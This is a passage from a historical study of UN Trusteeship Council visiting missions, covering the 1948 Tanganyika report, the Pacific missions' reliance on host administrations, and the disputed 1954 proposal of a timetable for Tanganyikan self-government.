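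Britain objected that elections would produce spokesmen for sectional interests, less in touch with ordinary people than the members it had chosen. It wanted to build up elected tribal, district and provincial councils first. The plan was coherent, but it let the government decide when each stage was ready. Britain's case against Swahili in the legislature was more practical, since the language was still adding words for modern government and translators would struggle to put laws into it.

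The mission was weakest on finance. It wanted more schools and hospitals, but Britain complained that it had not explained how to pay for them and had opposed the European farming that helped fund such services. Tweedsmuir's quotations show that the mission did call finance the crucial problem, and its plan to keep non-African managers on the German estates was meant to protect output. But it seems not to have connected the spending it wanted with the revenue needed to cover it, so a government that had to pass a budget could fairly complain.

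Some of the generalizations about Native Authorities were also too sweeping. The mission had found "grave political weakness" among them in several provinces, while admitting that its visits there were very short. Lord Rennell pointed out that it had seen only six of the eight provinces. According to Britain, the members missed the Pare and the Sambaa because they had asked for a less strenuous itinerary. Britain considered the Pare among the most progressive people in the territory and said the Sambaa had been the first to elect women to their councils.

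The mission reported an assurance from Creech Jones that Britain would not change the arrangement with Kenya and Uganda again without the consent of Tanganyika's African inhabitants. Britain replied that the members "must have misheard or misunderstood" him, and that it would consult Africans but could not promise to obtain their consent. Neither side produced an agreed record of the meeting, so there is no way to tell who was right. But by publishing its version, the mission forced Britain to state in writing how much it was promising.

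Britain's last complaint was that the Council had released the report and begun discussing it before the British reply was ready, despite a request to wait. Colonial critics at home were angry with their own government. Colonel Ponsonby asked why it had not repudiated the report at once, and Rennell said that when Faringdon first proposed a debate there were only two copies in the country. The British annual report for 1948, which the United Nations circulated, describes the early debate as preliminary, and a New Zealand government report in Papers Past, an online archive, records that the Council put off considering the report until the governing states had commented. Britain therefore got most of what it asked for. It was unfair that 218 pages of criticism and petitions stood unanswered for six months, but the Council could not wait indefinitely without letting the host government control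 its timetable. A deadline for replies would have been the fair solution.

### Two from each side

Sayre had insisted that the members served as individuals, but few people in London read the report that way. Faringdon thought two of the four might be expected to have "slightly anti-Imperialist outlooks", presumably meaning the Chinese and Costa Rican members. Hailey suspected that the report was a compromise between those two and the French and Australian members. Rennell complained that the chapter on Kenya and Uganda listed other people's fears without giving the mission's own view, and said that if the members disagreed they should have written a minority report. Garreau had promised the Council that members could do this, but none did.

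The two-and-two custom that the Council went on to follow was much what Garreau had suggested in July 1948, when he proposed choosing delegations and letting them put forward their own people. The nominees usually came from their countries' delegations to the Council, according to the United Nations study of its practice. Five missions from the first decade show the pattern:

| Mission | Administering states | Non-administering states |
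|---|---|---|
| East Africa, 1948 | France, Australia | China, Costa Rica |
| West Africa, 1949 | United States, Belgium | Iraq, Mexico |
| The two Togolands, 1955 | Australia, United States | India, Syria |
| The two Cameroons, 1955 | Belgium, United States | Haiti, China |
| Pacific, 1956 | United Kingdom, Belgium | Guatemala, India |

The method settled the dispute over membership by compromise. States held the places, as Tsarapkin wanted, and the people who filled them answered only to the Council, as Sayre wanted. Khalidy never got his majority. Tsarapkin had feared that some members would be left out, and his own country was left out of these five missions even though the Council now chose by state.

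Using delegates had an advantage, as Ryckmans had pointed out in 1948, because members brought what they had seen back to the Council's later meetings. An outside expert's involvement would have ended with his report. A delegate who had visited a sisal estate could put better questions to a special representative than one who had only read about it.

The equal numbers made a mission balanced, but not necessarily independent. An independent inspector has no stake in the result, whereas every member of a balanced mission may have one, and the hope is that opposing interests will cancel out. In 1948 this worked fairly well on land and wages, where the four members agreed on recommendations that Britain disliked. It worked badly on the services Tanganyika shared with Kenya and Uganda, where the members may have been divided and gave the Council a summary of other people's opinions.

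Balance also does not remove interests that both sides share. All four members belonged to governments that had to keep dealing with Britain in the UN, whatever they thought of its colonies. They also relied on the Tanganyika administration for their travel arrangements, and their number had been set at four for that administration's convenience.

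## The Pacific, 1950 to 1953: time, route and dependence on the host

In 1950 a single mission had to inspect four Pacific territories: New Guinea, Nauru, Western Samoa and the Pacific Islands. They were spread across several thousand miles of ocean under three different administrations, and the Council limited the whole trip to 110 days. Only Western Samoa had received a mission before, so for the other three the inspectors had no earlier mission's report to compare with what the governing state told them.

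### One trip for four territories

The Secretariat's travel paper proposed sending six members instead of the usual four, for longer than on earlier trips. Hoo, the Assistant Secretary-General in charge of trusteeship, explained that delegates wanted more of their number to see the territories and thought the 1948 visit to East Africa had been too short. When the Council discussed the paper on 14 July 1949, the first speaker doubted that the plan was realistic (UN Trusteeship Council, *Verbatim Record of the Twentieth Meeting*, 1949).

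Laking of New Zealand had been in Samoa during the 1947 mission and remembered how exhausting it was to cover even one territory. This time the members would deal with three administrations and with Micronesians, Melanesians and Polynesians. He expected travel inside the territories to tire them far more than the flights between them. He thought they could physically cover the ground, but not in the time available if their report was to be as good as the earlier ones. He pictured them spending most of the mission "travelling rather uncomfortably by airplane".

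The numbers support him. The Secretariat had allowed 44 days for the Pacific Islands and 40 for New Guinea. If those figures covered only time inside the two territories, 26 days remained for Western Samoa, Nauru and all flights to, from and between the four territories. A later United Nations planning paper for the region allowed 25 days just for travel outside the territories, on a trip that did not include the Pacific Islands.

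Several delegates from governing states thought the visits could be shorter. Australia's special representative had said that a shorter stay in New Guinea would lose nothing. The American special representative considered three weeks enough for the Pacific Islands, and Pierre Ryckmans of Belgium had suggested 24 hours for Nauru. Ingles of the Philippines replied that a mission had to interview people and investigate complaints as well as look around. The 1948 mission had spent about six weeks in Tanganyika and still lacked time to comment on many petitions.

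There is little evidence that the hosts were trying to shorten their own inspection. Hood of Australia said his government would welcome the mission however long it stayed, and that its representative had only been answering a question from the Council's President about how long members could be away. New Zealand was also a host, and its delegate was the one who complained that the schedule was too tight.

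The members' own schedules were a firmer limit. Ryckmans said that 110 days was a long absence for delegates with other duties and meetings. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Verbatim Record of the Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1949) shows that six days later he had to give up his place on that year's West African mission because he could not be away so long. So the wish for longer visits conflicted with the wish to send experienced delegates such as Ryckmans, a former governor-general.

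The Council kept the mission at four members, by 8 votes to none with four abstentions. Noriega of Mexico proposed saving time by having the mission split up inside each large territory, which he thought would cut the days needed by a third or a half. Henri Laurentie of France said his own mission had done this in 1948. Members had gone separately to some places in Tanganyika and Ruanda-Urundi and reported back to the others, and all four had taken responsibility for the result. Ryckmans added that four members could form two pairs, each with one member from a governing state. One pair could go to Ponape while the other went to Truk, both in the American territory of the Pacific Islands. He did not want one pair in New Guinea and the other in the Pacific Islands, because then nobody would have seen both. The Council left the decision to the mission.

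Splitting up lets a mission visit more places, but only two people can then vouch for what happened at each stop, and the host has to find transport and guides for two parties.

The single route also made it harder to choose members. New Zealand had never served on a regular mission and knew the region well, but it could hardly inspect its own administration in Samoa. Noriega suggested replacing it for that leg. Ryckmans preferred to excuse Australia, New Zealand and the United States from Pacific missions and send them to regions where the difficulty would not arise, such as East Africa. The Council accepted the United Kingdom's nominee, Sir Alan Burns, although Britain shared responsibility for Nauru.

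### Who chose the places

Hood pointed out that nobody could say whether 40 days was too long or too short for New Guinea without knowing where the mission would go. The mission could not visit every island and township, so someone had to choose which ones. Australia had already drawn up a provisional schedule for New Guinea, and Hood suggested that a small committee prepare similar schedules for all four territories, listing the exact places to visit.

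Noriega thought a committee unnecessary, since each governing state could simply submit an itinerary for its own territory. He admitted that his delegation could not comment on these in detail because it did not know the territories. Ryckmans objected that asking an administration for an itinerary before fixing the length of the visit was like asking an architect for a house without telling him whether you wanted one bedroom or eighty rooms. He added that if anyone asked him how long it took to study New Guinea, he would say a year.

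Burns argued that the mission itself should settle the details once it was formed, "in consultation with the appropriate Administering Authorities". The President, Roger Garreau of France, agreed, and said that when the Council last discussed a mission, it had not ordered the mission to visit particular places. The Council then set only a maximum of 110 days.

This was probably the best rule available. A committee in New York would have worked from the same host schedules, months earlier, and left the mission less room to depart from them. Hoo had also said that the mission could change the order of its visits or stay a few days longer in one territory than planned. But Noriega's admission shows how unequal the consultation would be. The Australians knew which places a visitor could reach in a day and what he would find there, and the four visitors would mostly have to rely on what the Australians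 told them.

The host's advice mattered as much in choosing the season. On 1 February 1951 the Council discussed dates for the next East African mission (UN Trusteeship Council, *Official Records, Eighth Session, 317th Meeting*, 1951). Awni Khalidy of Iraq, usually a strict defender of the missions' independence, suggested that Burns fix the time with the Secretariat. Ryckmans said July to September was best for Tanganyika and Ruanda-Urundi. Burns preferred mid-September for Tanganyika and thought October would suit the Italians in Somaliland. Ryckmans agreed, and the Council approved provisional dates, subject to anything Italy might add. No delegate from a non-administering state said which months were best.

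### Assisted or serviced

In January 1950 the Council met in Geneva to write the Pacific mission's terms of reference, and argued about the first paragraph at two meetings. The draft had the Secretariat "assisting" the mission. Khalidy preferred "servicing" because he feared that staff instructed to assist might think they were entitled to act against the members' wishes.

His worry had some basis. Hoo had told the Council the previous July that the mission staff took notes, dealt with people who wanted to petition orally, and wrote the first draft of every report. Members sometimes volunteered to draft a paper, he said, then asked the staff to do it two days later. He wanted six people for the Pacific, five from the Trusteeship Department and one finance officer. On the Samoan mission, the principal secretary had also handled the money and had paid many expenses out of his own pocket.

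Burns, a former colonial governor, said that a secretariat should know its place and that there was no point in sending a mission if its staff made the decisions. Laurentie proposed wording for the paragraph that the Council adopted unanimously, according to the United Nations records of the meeting. The mission would decide what Secretariat services it needed after consulting the Secretary-General, who would choose the staff. It would also have the help of "such members of the local administrations as may be appointed by the latter".

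The second half of that sentence got far less attention. Ryckmans had called any mention of local officials unnecessary because the trusteeship agreements already provided for their help. So the mission ended up with a say over its UN staff but none over the local officials who would travel with it. The staff, whom Khalidy was worried about, were the smaller risk because their employer had no stake in the territories.

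The Council also softened the instruction on what to report. The General Assembly had asked missions to report "fully" on progress towards the goals of trusteeship, and on steps towards self-government in particular. Ryckmans did not want to give the mission more responsibility than its time allowed, and at his suggestion the Council changed "fully" to "as fully as possible". Khalidy objected that the Assembly obviously did not expect anyone to visit every corner of the islands, and that the Council should not take liberties with its words. Burns, who was to chair the mission, disagreed, saying that it could not submit a full report on all the Pacific territories even if it stayed five months. Ryckmans's wording described the job more accurately, and it also made the report harder to fault, since any gap could be blamed on lack of time.

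### What a mission got from its host

The planning paper for the trip after 1950 assumed that members would want to confer with ministers and officials, in Canberra about New Guinea and in Wellington about Samoa. They would hear the government's account of each territory before seeing it, as Francis Sayre and Ryckmans had done in 1947.

Hoo said in 1949 that the UN did not yet know how it would move the mission around, but that the mission would be "more free" to travel about once it arrived if one of the governing states provided transport free of charge. He was thinking of the budget, since a mission that paid for its own aircraft would run up extra costs whenever it changed its route. But a mission on a borrowed aircraft has to explain each change of plan to the people it is inspecting, who can tell it that the landing strip is too short or the weather too bad. They may well be right,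 but the visitors cannot easily check.

When Hoo justified his six staff, he mentioned languages several times, but he meant those of the visiting mission's members. A delegate who spoke only Spanish, for example, would need a translator. The people of New Guinea speak hundreds of languages, and no UN staff of six could have covered them, so interpreters for village meetings had to come from inside the territory, presumably from the administration or the Christian missions.

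An interpreter on the administration's payroll can change what people are willing to tell the visitors, even if the translation is accurate. In Samoa the members had learned in private that some people had doubts about the petition, which was fairly safe to admit because the government shared those doubts. But a villager in New Guinea who wanted to complain about the patrol officer in charge of his area might have to do it through someone who worked for that officer.

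Hosts also wrote reports for the inspectors. For the 1953 visit, the office of the High Commissioner, who headed the American administration in the Pacific Islands, produced the 40-page *Report, prepared by the High Commissioner for the United Nations Visiting Mission* (1953). Such a report is useful to a mission because the annual report it would otherwise rely on could be a year or more out of date. But Ingles had said in 1949 that one purpose of a visit was to check the annual reports. A newer report from the same government gives the mission more recent information but no independent check, and it can also steer the visitors' questions towards the subjects that the administration thought worth covering.

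### Resolution 434(V)

The General Assembly was less satisfied with short visits than the Council was. On 2 December 1950 it adopted resolution 434(V) by 41 votes to none with 14 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Organization and methods of functioning of visiting missions* (1950). Australia and Belgium abstained, as did China, a non-administering member of the Council.

The resolution asked the Council to review how missions worked, and gave it a list of aims:

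- Missions should stay in each territory long enough to do the job properly.
- Each mission should visit fewer territories, for longer, and no less often.
- Itineraries should be flexible.
- Missions should look into petitions on the spot.
- Members should come, as far as possible, from the delegates who sat on the Council.
- The inhabitants should learn how the trusteeship system worked.

When the Council took this up on 1 February 1951, Laurentie said that earlier missions had done their work extremely well "regardless of the length of time at their disposal". He regretted what he saw as a slight censure of them in the first point. He saw no practical value in assigning fewer territories to each mission, since the Council had already agreed that East Africa did not need separate missions. He considered most of the other points existing practice. Ryckmans thought the Assembly had made its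 suggestions because most of its members had never worked in the Council and did not know the missions' problems. Sayre pointed out that fewer territories per mission would mean more missions and higher costs.

The objection about money was sound, and Ryckmans was right that the Assembly could not have more missions and also staff them all with Council delegates. Laurentie's defence is harder to accept. His own mission had spent about six weeks in Tanganyika, which both Britain and the Philippines had said was too little. Britain used this to discount the criticisms, and the Philippine delegate used it to explain the unanswered petitions.

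Khalidy was the only speaker who wanted to go beyond existing practice. He said the Council should provide the money and let each mission decide how long to stay in each place.

The Council gave the review to a committee of four. Three members, Burns, Khalidy and Laurentie, had each chaired a mission, and the fourth was a delegate from Argentina. The three knew the practical difficulties first-hand, but they were also judging their own trips. Khalidy expected the committee to need one or two meetings, and the Council gave it a week. The committee did not favour narrower trips, and the Council did not act until 6 June. The resolution it then passed, the UN Trusteeship Council's *Organization and methods of functioning of visiting missions* (1951), is one page long, according to its catalogue entry.

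### Whether the visits got longer

The easiest way to judge the review is to count the days that missions spent in each territory. The annexes to the United Nations studies of the Council's practice give this figure for most territories from 1955 onwards. In the table below, the 1948 figure is the one Ingles gave the Council. The 1953 figure comes from the dates on the High Commissioner's report, 17 February to 9 March, which are presumably the dates of the visit.

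| Territory | Earlier stay | Later stay |
|---|---|---|
| Tanganyika | About 6 weeks in 1948 | 40 days in 1957 |
| British Cameroons | 17 days in 1955 | 16 days in 1958 |
| French Cameroons | 32 days in 1955 | 23 days in 1958 |
| New Guinea | 35 days in 1956 | 31 days in 1959 |
| Pacific Islands | 21 days in 1953 | 28 days in 1956, 29 in 1959 |

Only the Pacific Islands gained visiting time, and from a low base. The 21 days spent there in 1953 matched the American representative's 1949 suggestion but were less than half of the 44 the Secretariat had provisionally planned that year. The New Guinea stay never got back to the 40 days estimated in 1949.

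Other evidence agrees with the table. Laurentie had told the Council that the 1951 mission would spend longer in East Africa than his own had, but the 1951 mission also had to visit Somaliland, which was not yet a trust territory in 1948. According to the United Nations study of the years to 1956, the 1954 East African mission and the 1956 Pacific mission had substantially the same length and route as earlier missions to those regions. The study records no further decision on how long missions should stay or how many territories they should visit.

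The figures also cast doubt on the Assembly's idea that a mission with fewer territories would stay longer in each. In 1959 Western Samoa got a mission of its own, which left the other Pacific mission with three territories to visit instead of four. That mission was away for 81 days, compared with 105 in 1956, and spent four fewer days in New Guinea.

The planning paper for the trip after 1950 had supported the same conclusion. It suggested 74 days in the field for one mission: 36 in New Guinea, 18 in the Pacific Islands, 14 in Western Samoa and 6 in Nauru. Sending two missions would have added only four days in the field, for a combined total of 78, but would have shortened each delegate's absence.

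When the Council did divide a region, it did so because of questions about a territory's future status, not to inspect the administration more closely. It separated the two Togolands from the Cameroons in 1955 because the Assembly wanted a special study of whether the Togolands should unite. Western Samoa got its own mission because New Zealand asked for one. New Zealand had told the Council in 1958 that it hoped to propose ideas for ending trusteeship, and that a separate group could study the territory's problems and its people's wishes intensively. The Council also asked the 1958 mission to the Cameroons to advise on how to consult the people about their future, although that mission had nine fewer days in the French territory than the one before it.

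### A guide or a filter

Missions probably had to rely on local officials. Four delegates from New York could not have found their way around New Guinea, or spoken to many people there, without help from those who governed it. To do without that help, the UN would have needed its own aircraft, interpreters and staff who had lived in the territory. The Assembly, which wanted longer visits, would have had to approve the money for them. The trusteeship agreements also obliged hosts to help, so it would be odd to treat their help as suspicious.

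Officials could also make a report more accurate. A district officer at the meeting could have corrected the Sukumaland chiefs' complaints about lost land before the 1948 mission printed them.

The opposite reading is that the officials filtered what a mission saw, even if they acted in good faith. An official with a few days to fill will tend to choose places with a landing strip, somewhere to sleep and a school or hospital worth showing. The worst-served villages are often the hardest to reach, so a route chosen for convenience will flatter the administration. The best evidence of an effect is the contrast that the 1948 mission found in Tanganyika between the sisal estates the growers had arranged for it to see and the one it saw without such arrangements. This is the only direct comparison of arranged and unarranged visits from the early missions.

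Mission members could also limit what they saw. Britain maintained that the 1948 mission missed two peoples in Tanganyika because its members had asked for an easier itinerary. Laking's warning about tired inspectors also applies, because someone at the end of a long flight is less likely to refuse the host's programme and ask for a different village.

Both readings are right but incomplete, and it matters more whether a mission could check what its guides told it. It could do so by changing the route, splitting up, talking to people with no official in the room, or following up a complaint where it had arisen. All of these took days, so the Council's failure to lengthen the visits made missions more dependent on their hosts. A mission with a month in New Guinea that made an unplanned two-day detour had to drop a planned stop and disappoint the people waiting there.

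Following up complaints was the most promising of these checks, because petitioners can name places the host has left off the schedule. The Dominican delegate, de Marchena, told the Council in 1951 that Khalidy's West African mission had tried to examine petitions on the spot and that this had worked very well. The Pacific missions had few petitions to follow up. Of the petitions the Council had dealt with individually by August 1956, 703 came from the French Cameroons and only 67 from all four Pacific territories. Ten came from New Guinea, so missions there had almost no written complaints to direct them to places the Australians had not suggested. People there may have had fewer grievances, but it seems at least as likely that few of them could write to the UN or knew they were allowed to.

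## Tanganyika, 1954: the report that proposed a timetable for self-government

The first mission to Tanganyika, in 1948, found that Britain knew its next steps there but had no definite plans between those and self-government. The 1954 mission tried to fill this gap. A majority of its members thought the territory could govern itself within twenty to twenty-five years, and they proposed a timetable. Britain called the proposal "wholly unacceptable", and both the Council and the House of Commons debated it through the spring of 1955.

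### Four members and a new political party

The chairman was Reid of New Zealand, probably the same Reid who tried in 1948 to reconcile the two theories of whom inspectors represent. The other members were Eguizabal of El Salvador, Jaipal of India and Mason Sears of the United States, according to the list that the Colonial Secretary, Alan Lennox-Boyd, gave the Commons on 9 March 1955 (Hansard (1955)). As usual, two members came from governing states and two from others. All four also spoke in the Council's debates on Tanganyika early in 1955, so they helped to examine their own report.

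The mission took evidence from district commissioners and raised the question of a timetable with the Governor, who said it would be better to discuss it in London. There the Colonial Secretary told Eguizabal that Britain opposed the principle of timetables. Jaipal later said this answer had left no room for further discussion. The members therefore knew before they published the proposal that Britain would oppose it.

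Since the previous mission's visit in 1951, Africans in Tanganyika had founded a national political party, the Tanganyika African National Union (TANU). The party was only a few months old, and its president, Julius Nyerere, was a schoolmaster who had studied at Edinburgh University. Jaipal described TANU to the Council as a movement for self-government "on the basis of the equality of all". He said that its leaders were moderate and that it wanted elections and an end to racial discrimination.

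A TANU branch told the mission that it opposed parity, the British plan to give Africans, Asians and Europeans equal numbers of unofficial seats in the Legislative Council. Unofficial members were those who did not sit for the government. Until March 1955 there were seven Europeans, four Africans and three Asians among them, and the new Council would have ten of each. Tanganyika had about 8 million Africans, 80,000 Asians and 22,000 Europeans, so parity would give one seat for every 800,000 Africans and one for every 2,200 Europeans. The Governor chose all the unofficial members, because the territory had no elections to the Council.

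### Twenty to twenty-five years

UN Trusteeship Council records show that Jaipal, who had signed the report, gave its timetable for self-government as twenty to twenty-five years when he questioned the British special representative, Grattan-Bellew, on 25 February 1955. Grattan-Bellew used the same figure in his answer, as did the Syrian delegate, Tarazi, when he defended the report on 8 March. Nobody at either meeting suggested that the report gave a different figure. Counting from the report's release on 24 January 1955, that timetable meant self-government between 1975 and 1980.

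The mission intended the date to be adjustable. Jaipal pointed out that paragraph 431 of the report allowed for revising the timetable as circumstances changed. S. S. Liu of China described a flexible scheme, with a final target date and intermediate dates for earlier stages.

The best account of the majority's reasoning is Jaipal's speech in the UN Trusteeship Council's *Examination of conditions in the Trust Territory of Tanganyika* (1955). By then he was India's delegate, so some of the arguments may have been his government's rather than the mission's. He first argued that the mission had a responsibility to estimate how long self-government would take, because the General Assembly had invited Britain to do so and Britain had sent no estimate.

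Jaipal argued that twenty to twenty-five years was a realistic period. Before handing over power, Britain wanted Tanganyika to have a developed economy and a large body of educated people able to run the government. Jaipal thought the period was long enough to train local people to replace most of the 2,800 European officials. For the economy, he suggested asking the World Bank to survey the territory's potential and then borrowing from the Bank. He expected a fairly stable and educated middle class within ten years.

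He also thought announcing a date for self-government would help bring it about by giving Europeans, Asians and Africans a common purpose, lowering racial barriers faster, and leaving nationalists less reason for agitation and violence. Other African territories were advancing, he argued, and Tanganyikans were bound to notice. He said it would be unrealistic to put self-government "beyond the reach of the present generation".

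The majority used its timetable both as a forecast and as a way to hurry people along. A forecast should be as accurate as possible, but a timetable meant to speed people up should be somewhat shorter than they would need by themselves, and a government that has to keep the promise will object to it for that reason. The mission's supporters moved between the two uses, which made the proposal harder to defend.

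The timetable was one of several recommendations on political change. The mission proposed keeping parity for the life of the next Legislative Council, about three years, and then giving Africans more unofficial seats than either Europeans or Asians. It recommended introducing elections in stages and listing civil service posts that Africans could fill immediately or after training. It also wanted a quick settlement for the Meru, a people whom the government had evicted from land it then granted to settlers.

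### The chairman's dissent

When an MP asked Lennox-Boyd whether the chairman, Reid, had dissented from all the major recommendations, Lennox-Boyd answered "Yes" and called it "a very significant fact". He told several other MPs the same day that Reid had dissented from the main recommendations. Pierre Ryckmans of Belgium, a critic of the report, referred in the Council to "the majority" of the mission when he discussed parity, which is consistent with Reid having dissented. Reid therefore did disagree with the timetable, though not with everything in the report.

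The best guide to Reid's reasons is probably the New Zealand delegation's statement to the Council, summarized in the UN Trusteeship Council's *Conditions in Tanganyika* (1955). New Zealand argued that political progress had to rest on economic progress, and that nobody wanted a Tanganyika with its own constitution but an economy dependent on outside powers. Most of the territory's revenue came from non-Africans and would for a considerable time. New Zealand also said the mission had given little attention to economics, although New Zealand had supplied its chairman.

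It also opposed imposing elections on people who did not yet understand or want them. It asked the Council to withhold definite comment on the Meru while the government negotiated. Yet it agreed with the mission that Tanganyika should move towards abolishing corporal punishment, and it supported, with some conditions, the proposal for regular expert studies of the services Tanganyika shared with Kenya and Uganda.

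Unlike the 1948 mission, which had published no dissent, the 1954 mission made its members' differences public, so readers knew what the majority thought and that the mission was not unanimous. But this also let Britain cite the chairman against the report, as Lennox-Boyd did repeatedly. He never gave similar weight to the fact that Sears, the other member from a governing state, had joined the majority.

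### Britain's case against a date

Britain's written observations took up 58 pages of the *Report of the United Nations visiting Mission to Tanganyika, 1954*, as printed by the Government Printer in Dar es Salaam. Officials and ministers defended the observations in public with several arguments, some much better than others.

The best objection to a timetable was that it would be rigid. Grattan-Bellew said that Britain also looked many steps ahead, but moved one constitutional step at a time, consolidating each and learning from it. He argued that any stages fixed in advance would be arbitrary. Missing a date would frustrate people, and choosing a later one to be safe would discourage them. Jaipal asked about a tentative timetable that Britain could revise. Grattan-Bellew replied that timetables elsewhere had proved hard to change once fixed, and that changing one would unsettle the territory's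 politics and economy. Ryckmans similarly argued that Africans who expected independence in ten years would be bitterly disappointed by an official date fifteen years away, while some traditional chiefs would put off reforms in the hope of going back to the old ways once the British had left.

The mission's clause about revision does not fully answer this. When a government announces a date, the people waiting for it will treat it as a promise, and few will remember that the date could be revised.

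Britain was less convincing on readiness. Ryckmans maintained that Britain had refused to set a date because setting one was impossible. But when Jaipal asked why Europeans and some Asians were alarmed, Grattan-Bellew said they knew from experience that the country and its people "would not be ready" in twenty to twenty-five years. This was a confident estimate that the mission's date was too early, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that nobody could foresee the date.

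Grattan-Bellew had better answers on the practical details. He said the 2,800 Europeans were all highly qualified professionals or officials of district officer rank or above, and replacing them would take years. Private firms were also competing for the few educated Tanganyikans. On Jaipal's loan, he said that the World Bank usually charged more than the market rate, and that Tanganyika had no alternative to private capital and skill for the time being.

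In its observations, Britain strongly emphasized the effect a timetable would have on outside investment. Jaipal accepted that very rapid political change might scare capital away, but he objected to letting outside interests regulate the political progress of Africans. A later dispatch from the Governor of Tanganyika, which an MP read to the Commons in 1957, suggests that the date was not investors' main concern. The Governor summarized an argument that long-term investors feared "the goal of self government" would lead to a period of instability (Hansard (1957)). Britain had already accepted that goal in the trusteeship agreement. Without a date, investors still knew that self-government was coming but had to guess when, and it isn't obvious that this would reassure them.

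Jaipal also asked why Britain objected to a target for Tanganyika when it had voted for a much shorter period of trusteeship in Somaliland. Italy had ten years there, and the territory became independent on schedule in 1960. This was a good reply to the claim that fixed dates could never work. But Italy had accepted the date when it took on Somaliland, while the visiting mission was proposing to add one in Tanganyika eight years after Britain had signed its agreement.

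Britain also attacked the mission's accuracy. Its observations described an "accumulated substructure of error" that deprived the recommendations of any claim to authority, and Lennox-Boyd quoted this in the Commons. Britain denied that the best-watered and most fertile areas had gone to non-Africans, and Jaipal answered that the 1951 mission had also found most of the alienated land to be of good quality. He said the disputed facts about the Meru had come from district commissioners and from an official British report of 1947. British officials had thus often supplied the mission's small errors, as had also happened in 1948, though the mission should still have checked.

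Mistakes about the Meru could weaken the report's findings about them but had little bearing on the timetable, which rested on broad judgements about education, money and African politics. A corrected acreage would hardly have changed those judgements. Jaipal admitted minor inaccuracies and said they had not influenced any major recommendation.

In the Commons debate of 7 April (Hansard, 1955), Lennox-Boyd also asked MPs to compare the report with the one from 1951, when a mission had commended the situation from which the present one had developed. He was understandably puzzled, since three of the four inspectors in 1954 wanted much faster change than the Council had twice endorsed. A government that plans around one mission's approval has some reason to complain when the next mission withdraws it. However, a mission sent every three years is supposed to notice what has changed, and by 1954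 Tanganyika had an African national party that hadn't existed in 1951.

Lennox-Boyd's underlying claim was that the decision was "for us, and us alone". He accepted that the UN could inquire into the administration, and that Britain had to give missions every facility and study their recommendations. His position was a fair account of the Charter, under which neither a mission nor the Council could give Britain orders. Britain could therefore turn down the mission's proposal without showing that it was wrong, and could have rejected the date without attacking the whole report.

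### Who spoke for Tanganyika

Lennox-Boyd complained most often that the mission had paid too much attention to TANU and too little to chiefs and local councils. He told the Commons that 80,000 Africans lived in Dar es Salaam and that TANU had never claimed more than 162 members there, though it had many more in the rest of the country. Most of Tanganyika's 8 million Africans did not belong to it.

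These figures show that TANU was small, but not that anyone else was more representative. The government's preferred spokesman was Sir Charles Phillips, chairman of the unofficial members' organization in the Legislative Council, who came to New York to oppose parts of the report. India's delegate said Phillips spoke only for himself, and on 4 March the Soviet, Syrian and Salvadoran delegates supported India on this, according to the UN Trusteeship Council's *Examination of conditions in the Trust Territory of Tanganyika*. Phillips replied that his organization was as representative as existing conditions allowed. He also told the Council that only about 20,000 people were truly indigenous to Tanganyika and that everyone else was an immigrant from Asia, Europe or another part of Africa. The Haitian delegate, Dorsinville, thought it dangerous to treat people as immigrants because of where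 their remote ancestors had lived.

The Governor had nominated every unofficial member, so Phillips could not cite a single vote as evidence of public support, while TANU could at least cite its membership. The only good way to settle who spoke for the territory was through elections, which the mission had recommended and Britain was postponing. Grattan-Bellew said the pace of constitutional change should depend on how fast Africans wanted to move and were able to. But officials judged what Africans wanted from conversations on tour, local-language newspapers and meetings, and concluded that an overwhelming majority accepted parity.

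The government also had some control over TANU's size. John Hynd, an opposition MP, told the Commons that only six of the union's thirty branches had been registered under a 1954 law on societies. The government had refused to register three, including the one in Lake Province. He read out the notice of 1 November 1954, which refused registration on the ground that the branch was being used, or was "likely to be used", for purposes prejudicial to peace and good government. Two days later the district commissioner ordered the branch's secretary to hand over its assets. Hynd put the branch's membership at about 3,000.

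Lennox-Boyd answered that his information was confidential and that none of the banned branches had used its right of appeal. He argued that if the government removed one leader, the next would be in a difficult position, so it was better to close a branch and wait for better leadership. There may have been good evidence against these branches. But he had just told MPs that the mission should have discounted TANU because it had few members, and that argument was weak when his officials were closing its branches.

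### Who wanted a date

Nyerere spoke to the Council at the meeting before its general debate in March, and delegates on both sides then cited him. Liu said that Nyerere had brilliantly demonstrated the potential of the people Britain underestimated, and thought Tanganyika could very probably reach self-government within the period the mission had proposed, after another ten to fifteen years of British effort. Tarazi noted that Nyerere had supported a gradual introduction of elections. But Ryckmans pointed out that Nyerere had accepted that parity might have to continue at independence if Tanganyika still had racial minorities that needed protecting. New Zealand's delegate was pleased that Nyerere recognized the need for non-African investors.

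His performance in New York also won him some credit at home. The *Tanganyika Standard*, a local newspaper with no obvious bias towards him, praised his balanced views after he reported on the trip to a large open-air meeting in Dar es Salaam. But Nyerere's politics led him to resign from the Catholic mission school where he taught, after the headmaster asked him to cut down his outside activities. Lennox-Boyd denied that politics was involved, and told MPs that nine of the school's twelve recent examination failures had been in subjects Nyerere taught.

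In London, MPs who sympathised with TANU did not all support a timetable. Anthony Greenwood asked the government what it would change so that Tanganyika could govern itself within the mission's period, and Fenner Brockway defended the mission's members when another MP suggested that the UN should appoint "responsible people". But Eirene White, who opened the April debate and had met Nyerere, did not believe that a specific date so far ahead would help. She said it might even hold Tanganyika back, since self-government could prove reasonable sooner. She also thought the mission had given too much of its report to politics and had hardly noticed how badly the territory needed outside money. She thought three years was too short for parity, but only because members needed a little longer to gain experience, and she wanted elections to start soon in places such as Dar es Salaam.

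### A refusal in 1955 and half an agreement in 1956

In March 1955 the Council took up its usual resolution on the mission's reports, *Reports of the United Nations Visiting Mission to Trust Territories* (UN Trusteeship Council, 1955). On 4 May Lennox-Boyd told the Commons that the Council had not endorsed the mission's major political recommendations, "in particular the proposal to establish a time-table" (Hansard, 1955).

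The Council was evenly divided, so a timetable needed the vote of at least one governing state. France's delegate, Bargues, said it would be difficult and dangerous to fix a date for a territory not already close to self-government, and added that France faced the same problem in its own territories. Belgium agreed with Britain. The United States was then the most likely source of a seventh vote, because an American had signed the majority's recommendations. But on 25 February Sears told the Council that his government's view differed from his own. It saw merit in target dates for territories that were nearly ready, but considered a timetable too rigid for Tanganyika, where self-government might come before any date that was set.

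Lennox-Boyd explained in April that Britain would have voted for the Council's recommendations on Tanganyika if not for two of them. The Council had asked Britain to obtain the consent of the Africans concerned before granting land to non-Africans, and to pass criminal laws against racial discrimination if necessary. Britain would consult Africans about land but refused to give them a veto, much as it had refused in 1949 to promise that it would obtain their consent to the arrangement with Kenya and Uganda.

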